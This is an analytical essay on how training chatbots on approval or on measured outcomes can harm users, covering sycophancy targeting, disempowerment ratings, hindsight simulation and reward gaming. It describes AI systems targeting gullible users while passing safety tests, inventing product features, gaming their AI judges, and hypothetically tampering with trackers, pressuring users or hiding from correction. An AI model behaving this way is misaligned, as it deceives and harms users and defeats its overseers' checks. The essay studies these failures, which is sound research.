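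The users' descriptions made the two groups easy to tell apart, although the model could still target gameable users without being told that they were gullible. The larger weakness is that the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues decided in advance what would please them. The experiment shows what training does if some users reward harmful advice, but not how many real users do. The models were also small by today's standards, so how quickly they changed is little evidence of how quickly a current chatbot would. But the incentive comes from the ratings rather than the model, and a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has much more information about a user than a short description provides.

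### Why averages miss the harm

Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The model that had learned to target the 2% scored the same as before training. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, so a developer who relied on the tests would have been falsely reassured. Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either, because when a trained model wrote out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

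Measuring the average effect on users does not solve the problem. Suppose that a new version of a chatbot lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation, which is a serious harm, and leaves the rest unaffected. The average falls by 0.01 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations by the usual statistical test, researchers need about

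$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people in each group. For a difference of 0.01 that is 157,000 people with the new version and as many with the old one. If the researchers knew who the vulnerable users were and studied only them, the difference would be 0.5, and 63 people in each group would be enough. The UK advice trial, with its 2,302 participants, was more than large enough for the second kind of study and far too small for the first.

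Approval is even less helpful, because the users who are harmed are the ones giving the extra thumbs-up. An A/B test would show a slight improvement. OpenAI met a milder form of this problem with safety summaries, a feature that helps ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the feature in everyday chats. The feature did not spoil ordinary conversations, but a preference test in those chats could not have shown that it was worth having.

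### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

Finding rare harms requires examining very many conversations and picking out the worrying ones. Sharma, McCain and colleagues did this in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), using about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic.

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Anthropic's example is a person who, like the nurse, is wondering whether to quit a job. Claude might give her a wrong idea of which other jobs would suit her. It might lead her to put pay or job titles ahead of things she cares about more. Or she might send, unchanged, an application Claude drafted that doesn't reflect her real reasons for applying.

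A transcript rarely shows a user's values or what the user did next, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded conversations where these effects were very unlikely, such as most coding conversations, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then used a written guide with examples to rate each kind of potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

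| Kind of potential | What counts as severe | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or supplies made-up information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

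These rates are also averages, lowered by conversations about coding. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Claude seldom invented falsehoods and more often agreed emphatically with what the user already suspected, using words like "CONFIRMED", or wrote complete messages for the user to send to a partner or relative. Users mostly asked for this and seldom objected to the replies.

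The severe rates are uncertain. As a check, a person independently rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of potential and four for conditions such as the user's vulnerability. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This agreement is respectable, but 50 conversations are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate matters because severe cases are rare. There were roughly 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion. If Opus had wrongly marked just one in 200 of the 110,233 conversations as severe, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The first model also made errors in the other direction, discarding about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential when the researchers tested it. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their figures as precise.

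For some conversations, it isn't clear what a correct rating would be. The most common subject of possible reality distortion was what another person was thinking or feeling. Neither Claude nor the model rating it can verify whether a user's husband is manipulative. The guide therefore counts confident claims about other people's minds as distortion, whether or not they are true. That is a sensible rule for judging an adviser, but the figures presumably include some users who were right about the other person.

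### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than conversations did on average.

The researchers found the same pattern in every subject area, so it cannot be explained only by the fact that people can test advice about code, and give a thumbs-down when it fails, but have no such test for advice about love. The users may still have differed. Someone who asks to be told what to do and accepts the answer may be easy to please, and might have liked a more careful answer just as much. The Claude data don't show how the same user would have rated a different reply. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning participants to chatbots at random,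 and those assigned to an endorsing chatbot rated it higher. Their experiment shows that agreement can cause approval, and the Claude data suggest that the same preference exists among people with real problems.

People who press the feedback buttons are also an unusual group, and the group changes over time. The share of their conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, especially after May, when Anthropic released new models. The new models may have caused part of the rise. But as chatbots make fewer elementary mistakes, users have less reason to send a thumbs-down about such mistakes, so personal conversations would make up more of the sample even if Claude behaved the same way in them as before.

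### Regret and its blind spot

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Opus 4.5 also checked for signs that the harm had happened. In the one-week sample, it found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in about 720 conversations (0.048% of all conversations) and signs that users had acted against their own values in about 270 (0.018%). These two groups of users felt very differently about Claude.

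The second group were mostly people who had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, often to a romantic interest, a former partner or a relative. Many said in the same conversation that they regretted it, with phrases such as "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In the thumbs data, conversations like these had a much lower share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

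The people in the first group had come to believe, for example, that the police were watching them, that a dead person was alive and stalking them, or that someone was secretly in love with them. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and some had lost money or become isolated. Most showed no regret and went on believing. They gave Claude a thumbs-up more often than the average user.

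The low ratings for actions against users' values are unsurprising, because regret was one of the main signs Opus 4.5 used to identify those actions. The group would not include somebody who was glad to have sent a message drafted by Claude, or somebody who regretted it a week later and never told Claude. The low ratings therefore don't show that people usually regret sending such messages. The high ratings in the other group are more informative, because the researchers identified harm there by what users believed and did. These users had acted on beliefs that were almost certainly false, sometimes with serious consequences, and still approved of the advice.

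This is probably because people can only regret something if they have an independent standard to judge it by. Someone who sends a stilted message to an ex still knows how they normally write, and may get a reply within minutes. But a person who has come to believe in a conspiracy has lost the standard they would have used to judge the advice. If they accuse their brother and he gets angry, his anger looks to them like further proof. The researchers' summaries of such conversations describe users who treated ordinary coincidences and each confirmation from Claude as evidence.

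Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot harms 1,000 people by drafting messages they shouldn't have sent and another 1,000 by confirming false beliefs. If 30% of the first group and 3% of the second express regret, the developer counts 300 expressions of regret about messages and 30 about beliefs, and concludes that the messages do ten times as much harm. The developer then releases a version that harms half as many people through messages but twice as many through false beliefs. Expressions of regret fall from 330 to 210, while the number of people harmed rises from 2,000 to 2,500.

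A chatbot trained to avoid user regret could even cause this shift itself. When a user asks for help with a message to her sister, the chatbot could prevent regret by writing a kinder message or by convincing her that her sister deserved a harsh one.

Users may also regret good advice. An honest message may get a painful reply and still have been worth sending, and people sometimes blame an adviser for bad luck. But when users say a message didn't sound like them, they tell the developer something no outside expert could. Asking users again later, which some researchers have tried to build into training, should therefore catch more of the harms that people come to recognise. It won't do much for people who never find out they were wrong. For them, someone has to check the content, which is feasible when a user believes the dead are stalking him but much less so when he believes his wife is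 planning to leave.

The study also analyzed each conversation separately. If a user took Claude's advice and described the result in a later chat, the two chats would count as unrelated, so the figures for actual harm are probably too low. Those figures also depend on automated readings of what users wrote. For value judgments, the researchers found no cases of actual harm in the one-week sample and no examples to validate their method. They still report low approval for such cases in the thumbs data, but that result deserves little weight.

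### What a preference model rewards

In RLHF, a chatbot learns from a preference model's predictions of what people would like, not directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, favoured the same answers as users did.

The researchers used Claude to help write 3,600 invented conversations, each ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. For each of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers, and Opus 4.5 judged which of them supported disempowerment. The researchers then picked the answer that the preference model scored highest from increasingly large sets of answers. If the model tended to score disempowering answers above the others, their share among the picks should have risen as the sets grew, and if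 it tended to score them lower, their share should have fallen. The share changed little.

The preference model therefore favoured such answers less than the thumbs data would suggest. Perhaps its training for honesty and harmlessness offset what users like, much as OpenAI's main signal had restrained GPT-4o before the update. But the preference model would not have protected users. Full training can also push a model much further towards high-scoring answers than picking the best of 32 does.

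The result depends on which answers Opus 4.5 counted as disempowering, and some of its classifications are debatable. Sharma and colleagues admit that it sometimes classified answers differently for no apparent reason, or because one included something like "but you know best". In one of their examples, someone with a report due at five has eaten nothing by one, feels too tired to think and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". In one answer, the chatbot tells the person to stop, eat whatever is nearest, take ten minutes and then work for 45. In the other, it recommends much the same but adds that the user knows their own situation better, and ends by asking what sounds more doable.

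Opus 4.5 classified the first answer as supporting disempowerment and the second as avoiding it. The preference model scored the first clearly higher, and many hungry people would also prefer it. To find out which answer was better for this person, someone would have to ask them that evening whether they had eaten and finished the report.

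## Training on later outcomes instead of immediate ratings

Users can say the same evening whether some advice helped, but finding out how millions of users' jobs and marriages turned out would take years. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead has another AI model simulate what happens after a chatbot gives advice, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the simulated result. The Princeton team calls this Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, and published the final version of the paper in July 2026.

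### The forecast inside a rating

When the nurse from the opening section rates the chatbot's advice at the end of the chat, she is partly predicting how it will work out, and she bases that prediction partly on what the chatbot has just told her. If the chatbot exaggerates how easily she will find another job, she expects more from the advice and rates it higher. A chatbot trained on such ratings can learn to exaggerate. Liang and colleagues call the result "positive illusion," in which the chatbot invents or inflates the good points and omits or plays down the bad ones.

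*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related problem, in which people's feedback mixes what they want with what they believe will get it. For example, the nurse may want rest but reward advice about pay, believing that better pay will solve everything. In the paper's simple example, even slight mixing leads to behaviour that serves the person's real goal badly.

Liang and colleagues express the difference between the two kinds of rating as two expected values. Slightly simplified, they are

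$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[\,EU(s, z; \theta)\,\big]$$

$$V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[\,EU(s, z; \theta)\,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the true state of the world, such as whether other hospitals are hiring, $z$ is the user's state of mind after the conversation, and $\theta$ is what the user cares about. $EU$ is how well things are expected to go for the user from that point on. The foresight value averages over the user's beliefs $b$, which depend on $z$ and therefore on what the chatbot said. The hindsight value averages over the simulator's probabilities $P$, which depend only on the simulator's information $w$.

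The user's state of mind $z$ still appears inside $EU$ in both lines because it affects what she does next, which advice is supposed to change. The hindsight value only stops advice from earning credit by changing what she expects.

### How the training works

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The chatbot advises a user.
2. The user decides what to do.
3. A separate model, the simulator, works out the result of that decision.
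4. An evaluator who knows both the conversation and the result judges the advice, and training moves the chatbot towards advice that evaluators prefer.

The experiments used small Llama models as the chatbots and a larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, as both the users and the simulator. Each simulated user visited two online shops, consulted both chatbots and chose the better service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of advice to use in training. For the chatbots trained on immediate ratings, the simulated users compared the shops before learning what they had bought. The paper calls this standard RLHF, although none of the feedback came from humans.

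Liang and colleagues leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the chatbot's false claims can't be carried into the simulated outcome as facts. Suppose the chatbot claims that a television has a feature it lacks. A simulator given this claim might describe a happy customer enjoying the feature, and the chatbot would again be rewarded for the lie. When the conversation is left out, the claim can still affect which television the customer buys, but it can't add the missing feature to the simulation.

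### Buying a television

In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the prices and features, but the customer can't. Liang and colleagues score the outcome 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the customer buys a television without 8K resolution. If the customer buys an 8K television, the score is the price of the cheapest 8K television divided by the price paid.

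| Television | Price | 8K resolution | Score if bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 if it turns out to lack 8K |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest choice, so the customer bought B. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

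In another example, none of the three televisions had 8K. The first chatbot claimed that two of them did, and the second admitted that none did. Suppose, with an invented number, that the false claim leaves the customer 95% sure of getting a suitable television at the best price. The customer's forecast is then worth

$$0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) = 0.90$$

A customer who is told the truth leaves with nothing, which scores 0. The false claim scores 0.90 if the customer rates the chatbots by this forecast, but −1 if the customer has seen the result.

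### Results

Chatbots trained on simulated customers' immediate ratings earned high ratings but served those customers badly. On a scale from −1 to 1, one chatbot's average rating was 0.97, but its customers' average score was −0.71. Only unsuitable purchases score below zero, so at least 71% of customers must have bought something that didn't meet their requirement. The same model trained with hindsight got an average rating of 0.41 and an average score of 0.18. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

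Liang and colleagues then randomly assigned 200 people to shop with one of two trained chatbots. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
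|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were practically tied, so the second chatbot's honesty barely reduced its approval, but a developer who relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer it. Its users tended to give higher immediate ratings when their purchases were better. Among users of the first chatbot, immediate ratings had no significant relation to the quality of the purchase.

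The evidence is narrower than a sample of 200 participants might suggest. Participants chose among ten shopping problems, and the researchers had generated the chatbots' answers in advance, so the study tested each chatbot on only ten problems. Liang and colleagues report that the advantage was consistent across all ten. Participants were also spending imaginary money to meet a requirement someone else had chosen, in a five-minute task that paid $1.10.

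No one in the study used the original chatbot, before either kind of training, so the gap could come from hindsight training making the chatbot better or from immediate ratings making it worse. Tests of truthfulness on other subjects suggest that both happen. On one set of questions designed to expose invented information, the original model scored 57%, the version trained on immediate ratings 50% and the hindsight version 58%, so nearly all of the gap came from immediate ratings lowering the score. On another group of tests, the scores were 44%, 43% and 50% in the same order, and nearly all of the gap came from hindsight training raising the score.

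A larger reservation is that hindsight was unnecessary in the shop, where a developer could have checked the chatbot's claims against a table of every product's features and penalised the false ones. That table made the shop a good place to test the method, because the researchers knew the right answers. But neither the nurse nor a model that simulates her life has such a table, so for her question the method replaces the problem of judging the advice with the problem of predicting its results.

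### The option nobody chose

A user who sees how a choice turned out still learns little about the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. A $950 dishwasher had them, and so did a $770 one, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, found that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain about the extra $180. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81.

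The researchers call this partial hindsight, because the evaluator learns only about the product the customer bought. They also trained a version with "oracle" hindsight, where the evaluator sees the facts about every option, and its ratings followed the true scores more closely. In real life, hindsight is partial at best, because the nurse will see only how one of her options turns out.

Simulation has an advantage over asking users later, because a simulator can run both of the nurse's futures. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) does something similar with simulated businesses. The researchers return a business to its state on a particular morning and try four different continuations, with the same history and the same chance events afterwards, so any difference in the results comes from the decisions. Nobody can rerun a real nurse's year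 this way, so the comparison for her would be only as accurate as the simulator.

### When the simulator is wrong

When Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the small chatbot model itself, customers' average score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from training on immediate ratings. They argue that a simulator's mistakes are relatively harmless because they don't depend on what the chatbot says, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting the simulated result.

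This is true, but the chatbot can still learn to steer people towards whatever the simulator overrates. Suppose nurses in this position would rate their lives 6 out of 10 if they stayed and 5 if they left. The simulator correctly predicts 6 for staying but predicts 7 for leaving, perhaps because its training data contained many cheerful stories about quitting. Evaluators will then prefer the advice to leave, and the chatbot will learn to give it, which it can do without saying anything false.

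*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that reversals like this are almost unavoidable. The paper ranks strategies by the total reward each would earn, once in reality and once in a simulator. Any sufficiently varied set of strategies contains a pair that the simulator puts in the wrong order, unless the two rankings are identical or one of them treats all strategies as equal. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a pair or that the mistake will be large, but it does show that a fairly accurate simulator isn't automatically safe to train against.

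In the shop, the simulator only had to check whether a product had a listed feature. For personal advice, it would have to predict what people do and how they feel about it afterwards. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customers with real ones in ten scenarios, with 30 people in each. The model preferred the same shop as the majority of people in all ten, and 95% of its actions matched. But with only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority just 74% of the time would still have about a one in 20 chance of matching it in all of them.

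AI stand-ins for users have done worse in other comparisons with real people. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four AI judges could predict if people had liked parts of personalised research reports. The judges had examples and the same background material as the users, yet did no better than always guessing the more common answer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played customers of an airline or a shop. The simulated customers were too cooperative, seldom showed realistic frustration and rated the service too favourably. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 on an index of similarity to real users, compared with 92.7 for people themselves. More capable models were reliably better simulators only among OpenAI's GPT models, so greater capability may not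 fix this by itself.

The customers in that study were role-playing, so they had no real decision to make. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom eventually paid. Chen gave a simulator each conversation up to a certain point, asked it for the customer's next message, and had another model classify that message and the real one. The simulator imitated eventual buyers almost perfectly. But among people who never bought, 25% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Real non-buyers were weighing up the offer in 22% of messages, compared with 40% for simulated non-buyers.

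Telling the simulator that it could be bored, curt or impatient removed most of the average error, but it also made the eventual buyers too reluctant and still did not make the right people walk away. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time and real ones 45%. A chatbot that practised on these simulated customers would learn that pressure works. It might press the nurse to resign and never encounter a user who gets annoyed and closes the app.

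Simulators are getting better. *OdysSim* (2026) trained a small model to imitate people, and the model beat earlier specialised simulators on 22 of 23 tests. But AI judges scored the imitation during training, and the model began to game them. For example, it gave short, generic replies, which contained fewer details that a judge could mark as wrong. Adding a penalty for outputs aimed at the judge cut the detected rate of such outputs from 20–25% to almost zero. A hindsight simulator trained on AI judges' scores would need the same precautions against gaming as the chatbot whose honesty it was meant to protect.

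### When the outcome takes years

A developer could avoid simulation by waiting for real outcomes, but the ones that arrive quickly are little help in judging most personal advice. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on the user's next message. If someone asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph and complains, the complaint provides real hindsight about the paragraph. The nurse's next message might likewise show that the chatbot had misread her question, but it can't show whether she should have left her job.

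The theory in *RLHS* includes a limit on how much a short look ahead can miss. If each period's reward lies between 0 and 1 and the next period counts $\gamma$ times as much as the present one, then hindsight that stops after $N$ periods can misjudge the difference between two pieces of advice by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose the nurse counts each month 1% less than the one before, so $\gamma = 0.99$. All her future months together could then be worth at most 100 points. After three months of hindsight, up to 96 of those points are still unseen, and after five years, up to 54 are. Liang and colleagues use this formula to show that hindsight becomes accurate as the horizon grows. Hindsight about a dishwasher becomes accurate on the day of delivery, but hindsight about a career takes decades to do so.

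A simulator can look decades ahead in seconds, but its errors accumulate on the way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates a "safe horizon" for this. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the simulator's probability for any event in the next step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the size of reversal one is willing to tolerate. A larger reversal, where one strategy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality and worse by more than $\varepsilon$ in the simulator, is impossible as long as $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no greater than

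$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If the tolerance is one month's full reward ($\varepsilon = 1$), this simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A simulator whose monthly probabilities are wrong by at most one percentage point is then safe up to a horizon of 11 months. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the nurse's horizon is 100 months, and the error would have to stay below about 0.01 percentage points. No model comes close to predicting a person's life that accurately. Because the guarantee covers the worst case, a simulator may still rank two careers correctly well beyond its safe horizon, but a developer couldn't tell from the simulator alone whether it had.

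An immediate benefit can also mask a slower harm. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment* (2026), Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulated a person whose loneliness drifts over time and for whom repeated short-term comfort causes harm that accumulates. They trained some AI agents to maximise engagement and others to maximise long-term well-being. The agents trained on engagement learned to offer immediate relief that did not reduce the underlying loneliness.

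Immediate ratings would miss this harm. Suppose each comforting chat lowers a lonely person's loneliness score by 2 points for the evening but raises the level they return to the next day by 0.1. The person feels better every evening and rates the chat highly, but after 60 evenings their usual level of loneliness is 6 points higher. Even a rating taken a week after the first chat might miss the harm, because the level would have risen by only 0.7 points, which could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation over a week.

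The simulation by Adorno and colleagues shows what an agent trained on engagement would do if repeated comfort harmed people later. Because the simulation assumes this harm, it can't show that real chatbots make people lonelier, and experiments with real users have had mixed results on that question. Adorno and colleagues conclude that developers should reward well-being instead of engagement, or try to infer what people really want. The next section examines a fuller proposal similar to rewarding well-being.

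### When the advice changes the standard

All of this assumes that the user wants the same things before and after the advice. The formulas keep $\theta$ fixed, and it could hardly change in the shop, because the researchers had assigned the requirement. But chatbots can change what people want from their lives, and a hindsight rating given after such a change may be misleading even if it is sincere and well informed.

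Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it supports her old habits. Alice ends up really content and would give the assistant a high rating in hindsight, although the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

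A second example illustrates the incentive with numbers. A system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he would at first rate at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates each one at +100. The total is positive after three rounds, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them does best by converting him. The Claude users who kept approving of advice that had confirmed their delusions were in a similar position. In such cases, simulated hindsight might work better than a later survey if the evaluator saw a plausible outcome and judged it by Bob's original standard.

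But holding people to their original standard can harm them too. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn what a user named Charlie values at the start and then train it to satisfy those values in the long run. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would eventually have questioned them on his own. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose standard should count. Some reward manipulation, and others are so cautious that the AI may do nothing in many situations.

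Better information doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers training an AI to satisfy the preferences people would have if they knew more. This works when people are wrong about the facts, as the television buyer was, but a well-informed person's values can also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if preferences form partly through conversations with an AI, the AI helps produce the signal it learns from. A high rating then doesn't show whether a chatbot served its users or taught them to want what it provided.

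To find out when this may have happened, a developer could at least ask users before the chat what they would count as a good result, and later ask them to judge the result by both that standard and their current one. Suppose the nurse writes in March that she wants regular hours, and in September says she is happy working nights. She may have discovered that she likes the quiet and the extra pay, or the chatbot may have talked her out of something she needed. Her answers would show that her standard had changed, but someone would still have to read the conversation, and probably talk to her, to judge whether the change was good.

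## The proposal for an assistant optimised for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer at least one chatbot mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being rather than their approval of the next reply. Users would have to switch it on, and the ordinary mode would remain for jobs like coding and summarising, where people can judge the result at once. Anderson and colleagues argue that people trust therapists and mentors because they will say unwelcome things when it helps, and that a chatbot trained to please does not deserve the same trust.

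The evidence so far makes a strong case for the proposal. Training GPT-4o on user approval helped to make it flatter users, and in the UK trial, advice that passed almost every safety check left people no happier than small talk did. If users' long-term well-being matters most, the obvious remedy is to measure it and optimise the assistant for it.

### Over what period, for whom and in what role

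Any training method has to settle three questions, and training on approval settles them without anyone stating the answers.

| Question | Training on approval | Well-being mode |
|---|---|---|
| When does success count? | At the end of the reply | Days, weeks or longer afterwards, judged by clarity, regret and progress towards goals |
| Whose interests count? | The current user's | The user's, with limits on harm to others and checks on which groups get agreement or challenge |
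| What role does the chatbot play? | It complies unless a safety rule forbids it | The user picks a concierge, a collaborator or a coach |

As a concierge, the chatbot would write a resignation letter for the nurse from the opening section. As a collaborator, it would go through her options with her, and as a coach, it might ask why she still hasn't talked to her manager. If it pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the evidence or goals she had stated. She could overrule it or change its role.

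The question of whose interests count is the hardest to put into practice, because follow-up surveys of users miss people like the nurse's manager.

### The delay problem

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. The chatbot answers that the other person is probably busy. Each answer is fine on its own, but over several weeks such answers can keep the user from facing the situation honestly. A rater who judged each reply separately would not mark any of them down.

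Suppose the user asks 40 times in two months and then says, "I wish I'd seen it sooner." A developer who collects ratings after every reply has 40 favourable ones, while one who waits until the end has only this complaint. The complaint doesn't show which replies to change, a difficulty researchers call the credit-assignment problem. The first five replies may have been kind and sensible, with the harm starting only once reassurance became a habit. The user's friends and the romantic interest also influenced what happened, so the chatbot may have caused only part of the harm.

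Because such results are late, sparse and noisy, developers train models on whatever is quick to measure. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, by Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026), adds that long-term evidence mostly arrives after a model is finished and rarely affects how developers train the next one. The paper cites recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media, as a warning. Platforms that had optimised for clicks later switched to "long-term value", but they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which people may do because they are addicted.

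### Three training signals

Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways to train for later outcomes, which require very different amounts of resources. The least demanding is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being. In the romance example, a good reply might leave the ambiguity open, invite the user to consider the other person's perspective, and offer comfort without endorsing the user's interpretation. Another model could score this in seconds. But this method only checks the reply's content, so somebody would first have to show that such replies lead to better outcomes. A chatbot could also learn to use the right phrases without helping anyone.

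A more expensive signal comes from a model that predicts how things will turn out from an unfinished conversation. Let $V_0$ be its prediction at the start, $V_t$ its prediction after reply $t$, and $R$ the outcome the user finally reports. Each reply earns the change in the prediction, and the last step corrects the final prediction to the real outcome. The total is

$$(V_1 - V_0) + (V_2 - V_1) + \dots + (V_n - V_{n-1}) + (R - V_n) = R - V_0$$

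The intermediate predictions cancel out in the total score. Suppose the predictor gives 6 out of 10 at first, wrongly raises this to 8 after a soothing reply, and the user later reports a 4. The reply earns 2 points, but the correction takes away 4, so the total is −2. The chatbot gets quick feedback but can't increase its total by causing a wrong prediction along the way.

This protection disappears if the developer skips the follow-up and treats the last prediction as the outcome. The total is then $V_n - V_0$, and the chatbot scores highest by steering conversations towards whatever the predictor overrates. The method also doesn't help the developer decide what $R$ should measure.

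The most resource-intensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by what users say later, and preferring those that led to less regret or more clarity. Nobody has to work out which reply was responsible, but each comparison may take months. As the Claude data showed, regret also misses people who never discover they were misled. Anderson and colleagues recommend using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only where researchers have validated them.

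### Rewards from heart rates and exam results

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the much broader proposal that AI should learn mainly from the measured results of its actions. Silver and Sutton are pioneers of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. A health assistant's reward could depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on exam results. People's reports also count if they describe a result. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, while an expert who reads the recipe can only predict whether it will be.

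The main argument for the proposal is that expert judgment limits a system's performance, because the system earns no extra reward when its advice is better than the expert realises. Measuring outcomes also has an advantage where experts disagree. Averaging the scores of the Stanford study's psychiatrists could not show which of them was right, but measuring what happened to patients might. Like hindsight simulation, the method rewards advice for its results instead of its promises, but it uses real results rather than simulated ones.

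The user's goal would determine which measurements count, and a neural network would combine them into one reward. The system would then adjust the combination based on the user's satisfaction, such as when a fitness plan lowered someone's heart rate but made them miserable. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when systems act alone for long periods.

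For the nurse, the system might measure sleep, sick days and income. If it gave sleep most of the weight, it would tend to recommend resigning, because people usually sleep better without night shifts. The measurements would be accurate but could leave out what she valued about the job.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a sufficiently capable system would exploit any of these measures. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to increase sleep, or bribe the Spanish examiner. Adding the user's feedback doesn't solve this, because the system could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting the combination of measures doesn't help either if every available combination leads to dangerous behaviour.

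Developers currently deal with such behaviour by switching the system off, correcting the reward and trying again. Byrnes, who works full-time on this problem, expects that to fail once a system can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide what it is doing. He says that rewarding only the next hour's results would reduce the danger but also remove the ability to plan for the long term, which a well-being mode needs.

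Neither side disputes that replacing human judgment with measurement does not by itself prevent gaming, and Silver said on a podcast that he didn't want to claim "that we have the answers". The exchange leaves open whether people could correct a bad reward in time. Silver and Sutton think they often could, as when people change a target after noticing that others are gaming it. Byrnes argues from examples and from how such systems learn, but he doesn't prove that every reward must fail. He thinks a safe one probably exists, although nobody has found it.

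The argument is also about future systems that learn almost everything by reinforcement. Byrnes thought the chatbots of early 2025 were mostly friendly because they had learned from human writing, though he saw more bad behaviour as reinforcement learning played a larger part in training.

An ordinary chatbot has milder ways to exploit a measure. It could advise the nurse to sit quietly before taking her pulse, or steer a language student towards an easier exam. It would not need to intend to deceive anyone, because training will favour such advice if users who get it score better.

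### Whose idea of a good life?

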